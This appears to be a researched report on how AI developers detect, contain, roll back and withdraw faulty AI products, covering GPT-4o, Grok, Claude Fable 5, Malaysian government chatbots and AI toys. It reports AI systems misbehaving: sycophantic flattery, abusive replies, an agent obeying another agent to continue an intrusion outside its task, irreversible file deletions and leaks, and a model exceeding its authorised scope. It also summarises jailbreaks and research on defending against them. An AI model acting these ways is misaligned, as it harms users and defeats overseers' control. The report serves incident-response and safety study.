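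Outsiders may soon be able to check some of OpenAI's claims about its response times. In November, it gave four organisations access to parts of its internal systems, and one, METR, will assess its monitoring. But researchers told NPR that the access is narrower than the "employee-like access" chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Without access to Slack, assessors could miss a warning like the one in May, which staff saw and did not pass on, because Slack might hold the only record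 of it.

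## How long it takes to stop, roll back and repair

A developer that recognises a fault in a public product can usually reduce the harm the same day, but removing the cause takes longer. In April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt the night it concluded that an update had gone wrong, but did not restore the previous model until about the following Tuesday. In July 2025, xAI turned off Grok's replies on the social network X within hours of noticing that they were abusive, but took another three days to explain the cause.

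### Measures from narrow to wide

Most of the speeds below are estimates based on how each measure works, because O'Brien and colleagues do not say how long their corrective measures take. The times for changing the system prompt and rolling back the model come from the April 2025 ChatGPT incident.

| Measure | Speed | What it breaks | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block users | Minutes, once staff know whom to block | Service for innocent users caught by mistake | The fault, for everyone else |
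| Limit use | Minutes | Programs that need many requests or long sessions | The same harmful share, in fewer replies |
| Remove a feature | Minutes to hours, if the feature has its own switch | Every legitimate use of the feature | Faults in the rest of the system |
| Change the system prompt | The same night | Possibly behaviour in unrelated conversations | The tendency in the weights |
| Add a filter | Minutes for a word list, longer for a trained classifier | Harmless messages that resemble harmful ones | Whatever the filter misses |
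| Roll back | About 24 hours | Improvements in the newer version | Any fault the older version shares |
| Shut down | Minutes, once somebody decides | Everything built on the system | The cause |

Blocking accounts works when a few people cause the harm and it has not yet left the system. If a user designs a dangerous pathogen with a model's help, disabling the account contains the incident only if the user hasn't already shared the design. A developer can also cut off everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, but it has to prepare that list in advance, and attackers may try to take over the approved accounts.

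Limits on use can leave the main problem unsolved. In January 2026, xAI restricted Grok's image tool to paying users after people used it to make sexual deepfakes of others without their consent. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) called the restriction "a blunt instrument" that did not address the root of the problem. Other limits have side effects that a hurried team could easily overlook. For example, if a developer shortens the context window (the amount of text a model can process at once), any prompt longer than the new limit stops working.

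O'Brien and colleagues' list does not include changing the system prompt, which both OpenAI and xAI had to do. Changing the prompt is one of the few measures that change a model's behaviour for everyone without taking anything away from users. The developer only has to edit some text, but may have little time to test the new wording.

A shutdown does the least damage when a product is new. Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model that made things up, after three days. Few other businesses could have come to depend on either that quickly. When a company shuts down a model that other companies have built into their products, those products may stop working too, and in some industries people could die. Contracts that guarantee a minimum uptime may also push a developer to restore a dangerous model too early. O'Brien and colleagues recommend emergency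 exceptions to these guarantees, and agreed fallbacks for safety-critical customers, such as an older model or a human operator.

Deciding takes up most of the time needed for a shutdown, and some failures do serious damage before people can meet to decide. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. In one hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model starts giving unrelated answers at 1 a.m. Access for most customers shuts off automatically once users mark more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. The head of the security team then shuts the model down for the remaining customers while the chief executive is still asleep, because the company's plan allows it. Toyota has long given similar authority to its production workers, any of whom can pull a cord to stop the line.

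### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that such behaviour can be a safety problem, particularly for mental health.

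The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including fresher data, better use of memory, and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share *w* of the total reward, the two replies score:

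honest reply: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*

flattering reply: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

The honest reply scores higher than the flattering one as long as *w* is below one third. When *w* is 20%, the honest reply scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. At 40%, the scores are 0.68 and 0.72, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. A modest change in the weighting can therefore lead training to reward flattery without anyone intending it. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

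Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The company's safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of evidence OpenAI had added to the training, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass.

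Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these vague doubts against good results from tests and users and decided to launch, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The update was not urgent, and OpenAI could have spent a few more days finding out what the testers had noticed. Still, the decision to release it is easier to criticise in hindsight, and a company that cancelled every release a tester found slightly odd would release very little. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first, which would expose fewer people to a fault that the tests had missed.

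OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days after the release. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce much of the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback.

OpenAI's rollback took around 24 hours, which the company said it needed to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The previous version of the model already existed, so OpenAI spent almost none of that time on repairs. A developer that plans to rely on rollback should therefore allow time to move a very large service from one model to another.

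OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance. Its release notes also gave too little information. Users who noticed the flattery may therefore have had no reason to connect it with a new version, which could have made their reports less useful.

### Grok's instructions in July 2025

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed code that prepared posts on X for Grok. The change accidentally added old instructions to the text Grok read before replying. That added text was enough to make Grok praise Hitler, post antisemitic replies and call itself "MechaHitler" the next day.

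xAI's full statement, copied on the web page *groks instructies*, says that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. Other services that used Grok's models were not affected. If that is right, the same weights behaved acceptably in one place and abusively in another at the same time, and the instructions made the difference. Grok did not need to learn anything from its users to become abusive.

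xAI staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating. At about 3:13 p.m., the company disabled Grok on X, citing a rise in abusive use. The faulty code had been active for a little over 16 hours. Information Age reports a narrower restriction, under which Grok could still generate images but not text replies.

xAI also tried to limit the damage in other ways. It said that it was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). That article appeared about three hours after xAI disabled Grok, so the company had acknowledged the problem publicly by then.

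To find the cause, xAI used ablations, experiments in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time and see what changes. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) and Willison (2025) quote the results. xAI blamed three of the added instructions. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", the second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

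The last two would look harmless to most reviewers, and on an ordinary post they probably were. In a thread full of hate speech, however, following them meant matching that speech. xAI found that Grok gave more weight to the earlier posts than to responding responsibly or refusing. A test with polite questions could easily have missed this.

Once xAI had identified the cause, the repair was simple. It deleted the added instructions, then tested Grok on simulated versions of the threads that had triggered the abuse. It also rewrote the surrounding system, added monitoring and new pre-release checks, and promised to publish the new system prompt. xAI explained these steps late on Friday 11 July.

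The 16-hour figure depends on xAI's account of when the trouble started, which differs from earlier news reports. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), published before xAI's explanation, linked the behaviour to an instruction added over the previous weekend. It told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Information Age traced the posts to an update on 4 July. If the behaviour began that early, the exposure window was between two and four days. Both accounts could be partly right, because the weekend's instruction may have made Grok more likely to cause offence and the old instructions may have made it much worse. xAI has better evidence because it ran the experiments, but it also has a reason to prefer the shorter window.

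A similar failure had happened less than two months earlier, when Grok engaged in Holocaust denial after an update on 14 May. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification and promised checks to prevent anyone from changing Grok's prompts without review. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, members of Congress asked what those checks were. The second failure may have happened because xAI reviewed deliberate edits to the prompt but not code that could add instructions by accident.

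Replacing the model might not have helped either. Musk introduced a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, as he had planned before the incident. PolitiFact reported that the factors experts blamed for the old model's behaviour seemed likely to persist in the new one.

### The two timelines compared

| Stage | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The weights, through new training | The instructions, through a code change |
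| Onset | 24 April, when the rollout began | About 11 p.m. on 7 July, by xAI's account |
| Detection | By 27 April, about three days later | The morning of 8 July |
| First containment | Late on 27 April, by changing the prompt | Replies off at about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July |
| End of exposure | About 29 April, when the rollback finished | About 3:13 p.m. on 8 July |
| Exposure window | About five days, with less harm after the third | 16 hours 13 minutes |
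| Detailed public explanation | 2 May, five days after detection | 11 July, three days after detection |

The largest difference was in how long the problem took to detect. ChatGPT's flattery was harder to notice than Grok's public insults because it happened in private conversations and many users enjoyed it. Even a company watching closely could reasonably need a weekend to be sure that a model had become too agreeable. OpenAI might have recognised the problem sooner if it already had a test for sycophancy.

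OpenAI arguably acted faster once it recognised the fault. It changed the prompt the same night, though users were still exposed to the fault to some extent until the rollback ended. xAI has not said when on the morning of 8 July its staff noticed the problem. If they noticed it between 6 a.m. and noon, detection took 7 to 13 hours, and Grok kept posting for another 3 to 9 hours while they investigated.

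xAI could have avoided that second delay by disabling the replies before it knew which instruction was responsible, then running its ablations with Grok offline. This would have cut the window to between 7 and 13 hours, and a social network would have been without a chatbot for a few hours. OpenAI had a stronger reason to keep ChatGPT running, because many more people depended on it and some used it for advice on personal problems.

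Both companies would also have had more working hours to notice a problem if they had released their changes earlier in the day or week. xAI's change took effect at 11 p.m. in California, when few staff there were likely to be watching. OpenAI finished its rollout on a Friday, though it did monitor the update over the weekend.

### Rolling back a system that keeps learning

OpenAI knew which version of GPT-4o to restore because it had just replaced that version. A developer using live learning may have many recent versions to choose from. Suppose a company releases a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor does with Composer, and takes three days to recognise a fault, as OpenAI did. It will have released 14 checkpoints by then, and any of them could be the first bad one.

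Engineers can find the first bad checkpoint by testing the middle one, discarding the half that cannot contain it, and repeating. With 14 candidates, this takes up to four tests. If the fault raises the share of harmful replies from 1 to 5 in 10,000, a healthy checkpoint should produce about 3 harmful replies in a test of 30,000 and a faulty one about 15, which is usually enough to tell them apart. At 10,000 graded replies an hour, four tests would take 12 hours, compared with 42 hours to test every checkpoint.

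This method assumes that the fault appeared suddenly and stayed. If behaviour worsened a little with each update, no checkpoint is the first bad one, and the team has to decide how much decline it will accept. Going back further than seems necessary is usually safer. Live learning improved Composer only modestly, so losing some recent progress would not affect users much.

Conversations recorded during the incident contain the faulty replies and users' reactions to them, so a developer that trains on them again could bring the fault back. Deleting everything from those three days is simple but discards useful feedback. For a loop like Cursor's, that loss is small, because the restored checkpoint would need fresh data anyway. A company that trains on months of stored conversations would lose more, so it would have to sort the good examples from the bad.

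Stored memory can also outlast a rollback. If a flattering chatbot encouraged a user to quit a job and saved the plan as a settled decision, the restored version may read that note and build on it. OpenAI said memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. In its account, OpenAI did not mention cleaning up notes saved during the incident. Deleting all of them would also remove facts that users wanted the chatbot to remember. If the software recorded which version of the model wrote each note, the developer could at least find the notes written by the faulty version.

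Rolling back a model may also fail to fix long conversations that are already open. The faulty version's answers remain in the chat, and the restored version may continue in the same tone. Starting a new conversation avoids this, but many users won't know to do it.

Even after its weights, data and memory have been cleaned, a system may relearn the fault if it is trained on the old reward signal. If OpenAI had rolled GPT-4o back and then repeated the same training with the same weighting of thumbs-up ratings, it would probably have produced another sycophantic model. Testers would at least have had a chance to catch the fault before that model was released. A system that keeps learning while deployed could return to its old behaviour automatically, and if the fault took three days to become obvious the first time, it might take about as long the second time.

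A developer therefore has to stop the learning before restoring anything, and correct the reward before resuming the learning. For example, restoring an earlier checkpoint alone would not have fixed Composer's excessive clarifying questions.

### Weights that others hold

None of these measures works fully once somebody else has a copy of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework to models that people use through the developer's own service, because developers can't enforce most of the restrictions on openly released models. The same is true of stolen weights. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and people who want the harmful behaviour have good reason to keep the old one.

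Copies held by business partners are easier to recall, because a developer can require the partners by contract to withdraw a model when told to. The developer still has to contact each partner and wait for it to act.

Companies that rent out computing power could provide a further check. O'Brien and colleagues note that most large-scale AI services run on these companies' machines, even when the model itself is openly available. They suggest giving law enforcement a direct line to these providers, which could help identify who is running a harmful model and shut it down. This might stop a large operation, but it wouldn't affect a small model running on somebody's own computer. Tracing an incident to one customer could also be difficult.

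### Faster filters for new attacks

Researchers have tried to shorten repair by automating parts of it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give answers it was trained to refuse. Because attackers had publicly broken even some of the best defences within hours of release, the paper examined how well a developer could block a whole type of attack after seeing just one example.

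Researchers had a language model write about 1,000 variations on each observed example of six types of jailbreak, aimed at different harmful requests. They used these to retrain a classifier that checks each prompt before the main model reads it. The success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same types and by 93.6% for altered versions, such as an attack in Morse code when the example had used a different cipher.

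Attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time on average across both kinds of test without the generated variations, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. A simpler defence, in which a model wrote text-matching rules to block the attacks, also worked well on familiar types of attack but was much weaker against altered ones.

The improved classifier only slightly increased refusals of harmless prompts from real ChatGPT users. The increase may be somewhat larger for prompts from other sources, because the researchers trained the classifier on prompts from the collection used in this test.

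The experiment measured how well the repaired filter worked, but not how long the repair took. It also assumed that the developer could identify successful jailbreaks after the replies had gone out, so it did nothing to shorten detection time. The researchers warn that the approach is inadequate where a single answer could cause serious harm, and that attackers who know how it works may design around it. They tested it on GPT-4o and two smaller models, all now old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems or the attacks people use on them.

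### Agents that clean up after themselves

*AIR* extends automatic repair from blocking prompts to undoing an agent's actions. After each action, the software checks the result against rules written in ordinary language. For example, a rule might require the agent, whenever it runs code, to check whether it has copied a sensitive file to an unprotected folder and to delete the copy if so. The agent carries out the check and the clean-up itself, then abandons its original task and writes a new rule to block similar plans before it acts on them.

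The researchers tested this on three kinds of agent, all built on OpenAI's GPT-5. They gave average times for each stage, in seconds:

| Agent | Normal running time | Detect the incident | Contain and recover | Write a rule against a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10.2 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 49.3 |
| Simulated household robot | 20.8 | 8.6 | 22.2 | 94.0 |
| Web browsing | 74.3 | 11.7 | 25.9 | 36.3 |

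The software detected 542 of the 567 incidents caused by the coding agent, all 143 caused by the household robot and 44 of the 47 caused by the browsing agent. For every kind of agent, containment and recovery finished within about 40 seconds of the start of the check, far faster than any human response to Grok or GPT-4o could have been.

The checks also made safe tasks take 44% longer for the household robot and 40% longer for the browsing agent. The software raised no false alarms in 50 safe household tasks, but with so few tasks the true rate could still be as high as about 6% (the 95% upper bound by the rule of three). A busy service could not tolerate a rate near that, because each false alarm would end a customer's task.

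The high detection rates depend partly on knowing what to look for. The researchers wrote their rules from the test's own descriptions of each risk, but a real incident may involve something nobody has described. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection for the coding agent fell to about 85%. Some of its rules were too narrow, such as one that covered a metal fork in a microwave but not other metal objects. Others called for impossible actions, such as restoring a deleted file.

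A more serious weakness is that the agent judges its own behaviour. This is reasonable when it has made an honest mistake, but less so when it has a reason to continue. During the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued after another agent told it to. A separate model that could stop the agent would be a better safeguard in such cases.

Most of the coding agent's incidents, 445 of 567 (78%), also caused harm that could not be undone. They fell into 18 of the 25 categories of coding task, for which the researchers did not score recovery because actions such as posting a private file online or deleting one were irreversible. Responding within seconds to these incidents could only prevent a repeat.

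## When companies take a product offline

A company can switch a product off before it knows what went wrong, but many choose a milder response after a public failure. Microsoft withdrew Tay completely in 2016, while OpenAI kept ChatGPT running as it dealt with GPT-4o's flattery. Cases from 2022 to 2026 suggest that the choice depends mainly on how many people rely on the product and whether the company can separate the faulty part from the rest.

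### Claude Fable 5, withdrawn for everyone

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. On the same day, it gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to use in defending computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

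The order did not apply to American users, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It left its other models running. If it had already had a verified list of American customers, of the kind O'Brien and colleagues recommend for emergencies, it might have kept part of the service available.

The letter gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

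Anthropic argued that this did not justify a recall. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests itself while trying to get the order lifted. Its description of the problem also changed. On 12 June it mentioned only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, but its 30 June account included the exploit code.

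To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

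The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 slightly earlier, after the government approved it on 26 June. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to leading models before release and to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks.

### Two Malaysian government chatbots

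In August 2025, a test version of Malaysia's MyGOV app included a chatbot that answered questions about public services. SoyaCincau (2025), a Malaysian technology site, asked it about a newly announced cash-aid scheme and a petrol price cut due the following month. The chatbot replied that both had started on 1 July 2022. By the time the site published its article on 20 August, the chatbot was off and its window read "Akan Datang", Malay for "coming soon".

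The National Digital Department removed only the chatbot. People could still use the rest of the app, so the long pause caused fairly little disruption. The chatbot was back by 12 August 2026, when SoyaCincau (2026) tested it again. The app now labelled it a beta release and told users to check its answers against official sources.

The site found the new version better, partly because it referred users to the parliament's website when it couldn't name the speaker. But the new version also gave the wrong name for the chief minister of Negeri Sembilan, a state that had just held an election. Both versions failed on recent events, so a long pause is weak evidence of a thorough repair. The department may have improved the chatbot's limits and warnings more than its supply of current information.

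PMX AI was a WhatsApp "digital twin" of Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, meant to explain policy and hear the public's concerns. Business Today's *PMX AI Avatar Undergoing Upgrades, Says Anwar* (2026) dates its launch to 18 July 2026, but SAYS's *PMX AI Temporarily Taken Offline* gives 19 July. Wong (2026) reported in *PMX AI goes offline a day after launch* that users had been sharing the chatbot's odd answers and that nobody could reach it by the evening of 19 July.

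According to a notice to users, PMX AI would return at 8 p.m. the next day. On 28 July it was still offline, and Anwar gave no new date. He described the work as an upgrade and said "I only just tried it". A single reply from a chatbot that speaks for a head of government can embarrass him, so he had good reason to try it before the public did.

### Grok, kept online with limits

xAI took a milder approach to the sexual deepfakes of January 2026, limiting Grok's image tool to paying users and keeping the chatbot running. Charging for the tool reduces the number of people who can misuse it, and payment details may make some of them easier to trace. But a subscriber could still make the same image.

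Malaysia and Indonesia were the first countries to block Grok, according to Michigan Public's *Malaysia, Indonesia become first to block Musk's Grok over AI deepfakes* (2026). Malaysia's communications regulator said people had repeatedly used the chatbot to produce obscene and non-consensual images, including some of women and minors. It asked X and xAI for effective safeguards, and they pointed to the tools that let users report abuse. DW reports that the regulator called this insufficient and announced on 11 January that it would block Grok until effective safeguards were in place.

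As the regulator pointed out, a victim can report an image only after someone has made it and the victim has found it. Reporting tools can therefore shorten the exposure but not prevent it.

xAI could have switched off the editing of photographs of real people and left everything else running. This would have protected victims much better than a paywall, at little cost to other users. The regulator did not control Grok's individual features, so it blocked the whole chatbot, and Malaysians who had only ever asked it questions lost access too.

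Microsoft's cap on the length of Bing conversations suited its problem better than restricting a tool to paying users suits the problem of deepfakes. The cap prevented the long exchanges that triggered Bing's strange replies, but whether a user pays has no similar connection to deepfakes.

### Toys that were already in people's homes

Amazon removed AI toys from sale in late 2026. PIRG, an American consumer group, tested seven toys for its annual safety report. Two of them, a panda and a bunny sold for children as young as three, treated the tester as a child at first but stopped doing so as the conversation continued. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* describes how both eventually held sexually explicit conversations. The bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes of persistent questioning, and the panda's after 30 to 40.

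The panda could also resume a conversation a month later, and turning it off and on did not clear the problem, because the bad context was in its stored memory. A young child might therefore pick up a conversation that an older sibling had already pushed off course.

Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the flagged products after PIRG shared its findings. All five toys tested by a separate institute, run by the children's media charity Common Sense Media, failed. Amazon pulled those five within five days of the first findings becoming public, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon pulls most children’s AI toys and tightens rules for sellers*. On 23 November, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling such toys. On 2 December, Fairplay, one of those organisations, announced that Amazon had removed most of them. The announcement came roughly two weeks after PIRG's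 findings, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*.

Brands can sell AI toys on Amazon again once Amazon has approved them and they meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Fairplay told Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, that Amazon had missed a few toys and that it remained unclear how it would decide on approvals. eBay had not taken the same step. Amazon has said it won't sell the toys in California once a state ban takes effect, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*.

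Removing a listing prevents new sales, but children whose families already own the toy remain exposed. The campaigners therefore asked both shops to notify past buyers and offer refunds. The toy's maker, or the company that supplies its chatbot, could act faster. The toy sends what a child says over the internet to get a reply, so either company could presumably cut off the chatbot for every toy at once.

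FoloToy stopped selling its Kumma teddy bear after a safety group found in tests that the toy gave risky and inappropriate responses, then resumed sales after a week's review. Fox News reports that the company told customers it had strengthened its safety modules and content filters. A company can add a filter in a week, but that leaves little time to test it in long conversations with children.

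### Eight cases compared

| Product | Launch | First public reports | Action | Time elapsed | Whole product or one feature | Terms of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica (Meta) | November 2022 | Within three days | Withdrew the public demo | 3 days from launch | Whole | None; the demo did not return |
| Bing chat (Microsoft) | February 2023 | February 2023 | Capped chats at 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day | Same month as launch | One feature: long chats | Stayed online |
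| MyGOV chatbot (Malaysia) | In test release, August 2025 | By 20 August 2025 | Disabled the chatbot | Off by the day of the report; back within about a year | One feature of an app | Returned as a beta, with a warning |
| Kumma bear (FoloToy) | On sale by 2025 | A safety group's tests | Paused sales | Sales resumed after a week | Whole | Stronger filters, by the company's account |
| Grok image tool (xAI) | Already in service | January 2026 | Limited the tool to paying users | Same month | One feature | Malaysia required effective safeguards before unblocking Grok |
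| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | 12 June, from Anthropic | Suspended access under a government order | 3 days from launch; 19 days offline | Whole model | New classifier and government approval |
| PMX AI (Malaysia) | 18 July 2026 | 19–20 July 2026 | Took the chatbot offline | About a day from launch | Whole | An "upgrade", with no date by 28 July |
| Children's AI toys (Amazon) | Various | November 2026 | Removed most listings | 5 days for five tested toys; about two weeks for most others | One product category | Amazon must approve the brand |

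Eight cases are too few for firm conclusions, and the patterns below are inferences.

Companies usually acted after outsiders noticed the fault. Users shared PMX AI's answers, consumer groups tested the toys, and a news site questioned the MyGOV chatbot. The timing suggests that publicity speeds up action, but staff may have noticed the same faults independently. Fable 5 is the clearest exception. Amazon's researchers reported the jailbreak, the government acted on it, and most of the public heard about the problem only when the model went offline.

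Companies tend to take new or experimental products offline completely but keep established ones running with limits. Galactica and PMX AI were both offline within three days of launch, while Bing, Grok and ChatGPT stayed online. Anthropic's recall of Fable 5 seems to be an exception, because the company says the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But Anthropic withdrew it under a legal order, and said at the time that it disagreed.

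A company usually removes the smallest part of a product that it can separate from the rest. This, rather than the company's size, may determine how much goes offline. The MyGOV chatbot had its own window in a larger app, so the department could remove the chatbot alone. PMX AI was only a chatbot, so there was no smaller part to remove. To remove only part of its service, Anthropic would have needed to separate Americans from foreigners, and it couldn't. Large companies have more ways to turn off individual parts, partly because they have had more time and money to build them.

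Companies also tend to say more about a product's return than about why it went offline. Anwar spoke of upgrades, and the MyGOV app displayed only a message that the chatbot was coming soon. Anthropic did not publish a detailed explanation until 18 days after the shutdown, when it announced that the model would return the next day. A company has commercial reasons to wait until it can describe the repair along with the incident, but customers deciding whether to switch products need that information earlier.

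All eight cases became public, which biases the sample. If a company's monitor finds a fault and staff disable the feature within an hour, newspapers may have nothing to report. Monitors caught most of the incidents that Chen and colleagues studied at Microsoft, so news reports could miss many such cases, although the Microsoft incidents were mainly service faults. The public cases probably make companies look slower, and more dependent on outside pressure, than they are.

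### When switching off is worth the cost

The strongest reason to withdraw a product early is that doing so stops the harm while engineers look for the cause. If xAI had disabled Grok's replies at the start of its July 2025 investigation, the harm would have stopped then. Withdrawal also protects against faults nobody has found yet, whereas a filter covers only the fault its designers built it to catch.

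Taking a product offline mainly hurts people who were using it safely. The order of 12 June took Mythos 5 away from people defending computer systems, on the grounds that attackers might misuse a related model. The defenders had to wait about two weeks even in the best case. Amazon also removed toys from Miko, although PIRG's researchers had noted improvements in the Miko 3, which now lets parents turn its chatbot off entirely.

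A simple calculation shows how a company might weigh these costs. Suppose a service provides benefits worth *B* an hour, a suspected fault would do harm worth *H* an hour if it is real, and staff put the chance that it is real at *q*. Leaving the service on is worth *B* − *qH* an hour, and switching it off is worth zero. Switching off is therefore better when:

*q* > *B* ÷ *H*

If the harm from a suspected fault would be 20 times the benefit of keeping the product online, staff should switch it off once they think the fault is more than 5% likely, without waiting to be sure. For a novelty chatbot with a tenth of the benefit and the same possible harm, the threshold falls to 0.5%. This may partly explain why companies take new products offline so quickly.

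The result changes if the company can restrict the product instead. Suppose a restriction removes 80% of the harm and keeps 90% of the benefit, so the service is worth 0.9*B* − 0.2*qH* an hour. With harm still 20 times the benefit, the best choice depends on *q*:

| Chance that the fault is real | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.6% | Leave the service alone |
| 0.6% to 22.5% | Restrict it |
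| Above 22.5% | Switch it off |

A company that sees a 10% chance that its product is harmful can reasonably keep it online if a good restriction is available, but should otherwise take it offline. The numbers in this calculation are invented, and nobody can measure harm and benefit precisely in the same units. The result also depends on the restriction working as well as staff think it does. If xAI's paywall had removed only 20% of the harm from deepfakes, the case for disabling the feature would have been much stronger.

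Withdrawing a product can also reward attackers. People who enjoy getting a chatbot to say something outrageous may enjoy getting it shut down even more, and a rival could provoke a shutdown for profit. If a company withdraws its chatbot every time someone tricks it, anyone patient enough can take it offline.

Anthropic made a related argument about Fable 5. It suspects that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases. This is a good argument against such a rule, but it doesn't show that the reported jailbreak was minor, which depends on the comparison with other models. But if every company could defend a fault by pointing to the same fault in a competitor's model, a danger shared by the whole industry would never lead to a recall.

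Finally, a shutdown can hide the fault from researchers outside the company. Once PMX AI was offline, nobody outside the project could check which questions had produced the odd answers or whether those answers followed a pattern. Anthropic set up a scheme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks in Fable 5, but they could use it only once the model was back. A company can reduce this problem by keeping the withdrawn version available to a few approved testers and by saving the logs before anyone starts the repair.

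### What companies had promised to do

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of 12 companies. Nine companies set conditions for halting plans to deploy a model, and eight set conditions for halting its development.

| Condition in the policy | Companies |
|---|---|
| Halting both deployment and development | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
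| Halting deployment only | Naver, Amazon, xAI |
| Halting development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Neither | Cohere |

These conditions would have made little difference in most of the eight cases. They generally apply when a model gains a dangerous capability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, before the company has adequate safeguards. A chatbot that gives the wrong petrol price or talks about sex to a child has no such capability. Cohere's policy covers some of the more ordinary failures, including child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, but it is the only policy with neither kind of halting condition.

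The policies also focus on decisions before release. OpenAI, for example, says in its policy that it will not deploy a model with a high level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Withdrawing a model that customers already use is a harder decision, because the company has to take away a product that works for most of them.

Anthropic has weakened its commitment since METR's comparison, which used version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That is when competition is closest and companies are most tempted to cut corners, although there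 is a reasonable argument that a pause by one company may only hand the lead to a less careful one.

Seven months later, in September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI was already under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident, so the decision is only weak evidence of what it would do under less scrutiny.

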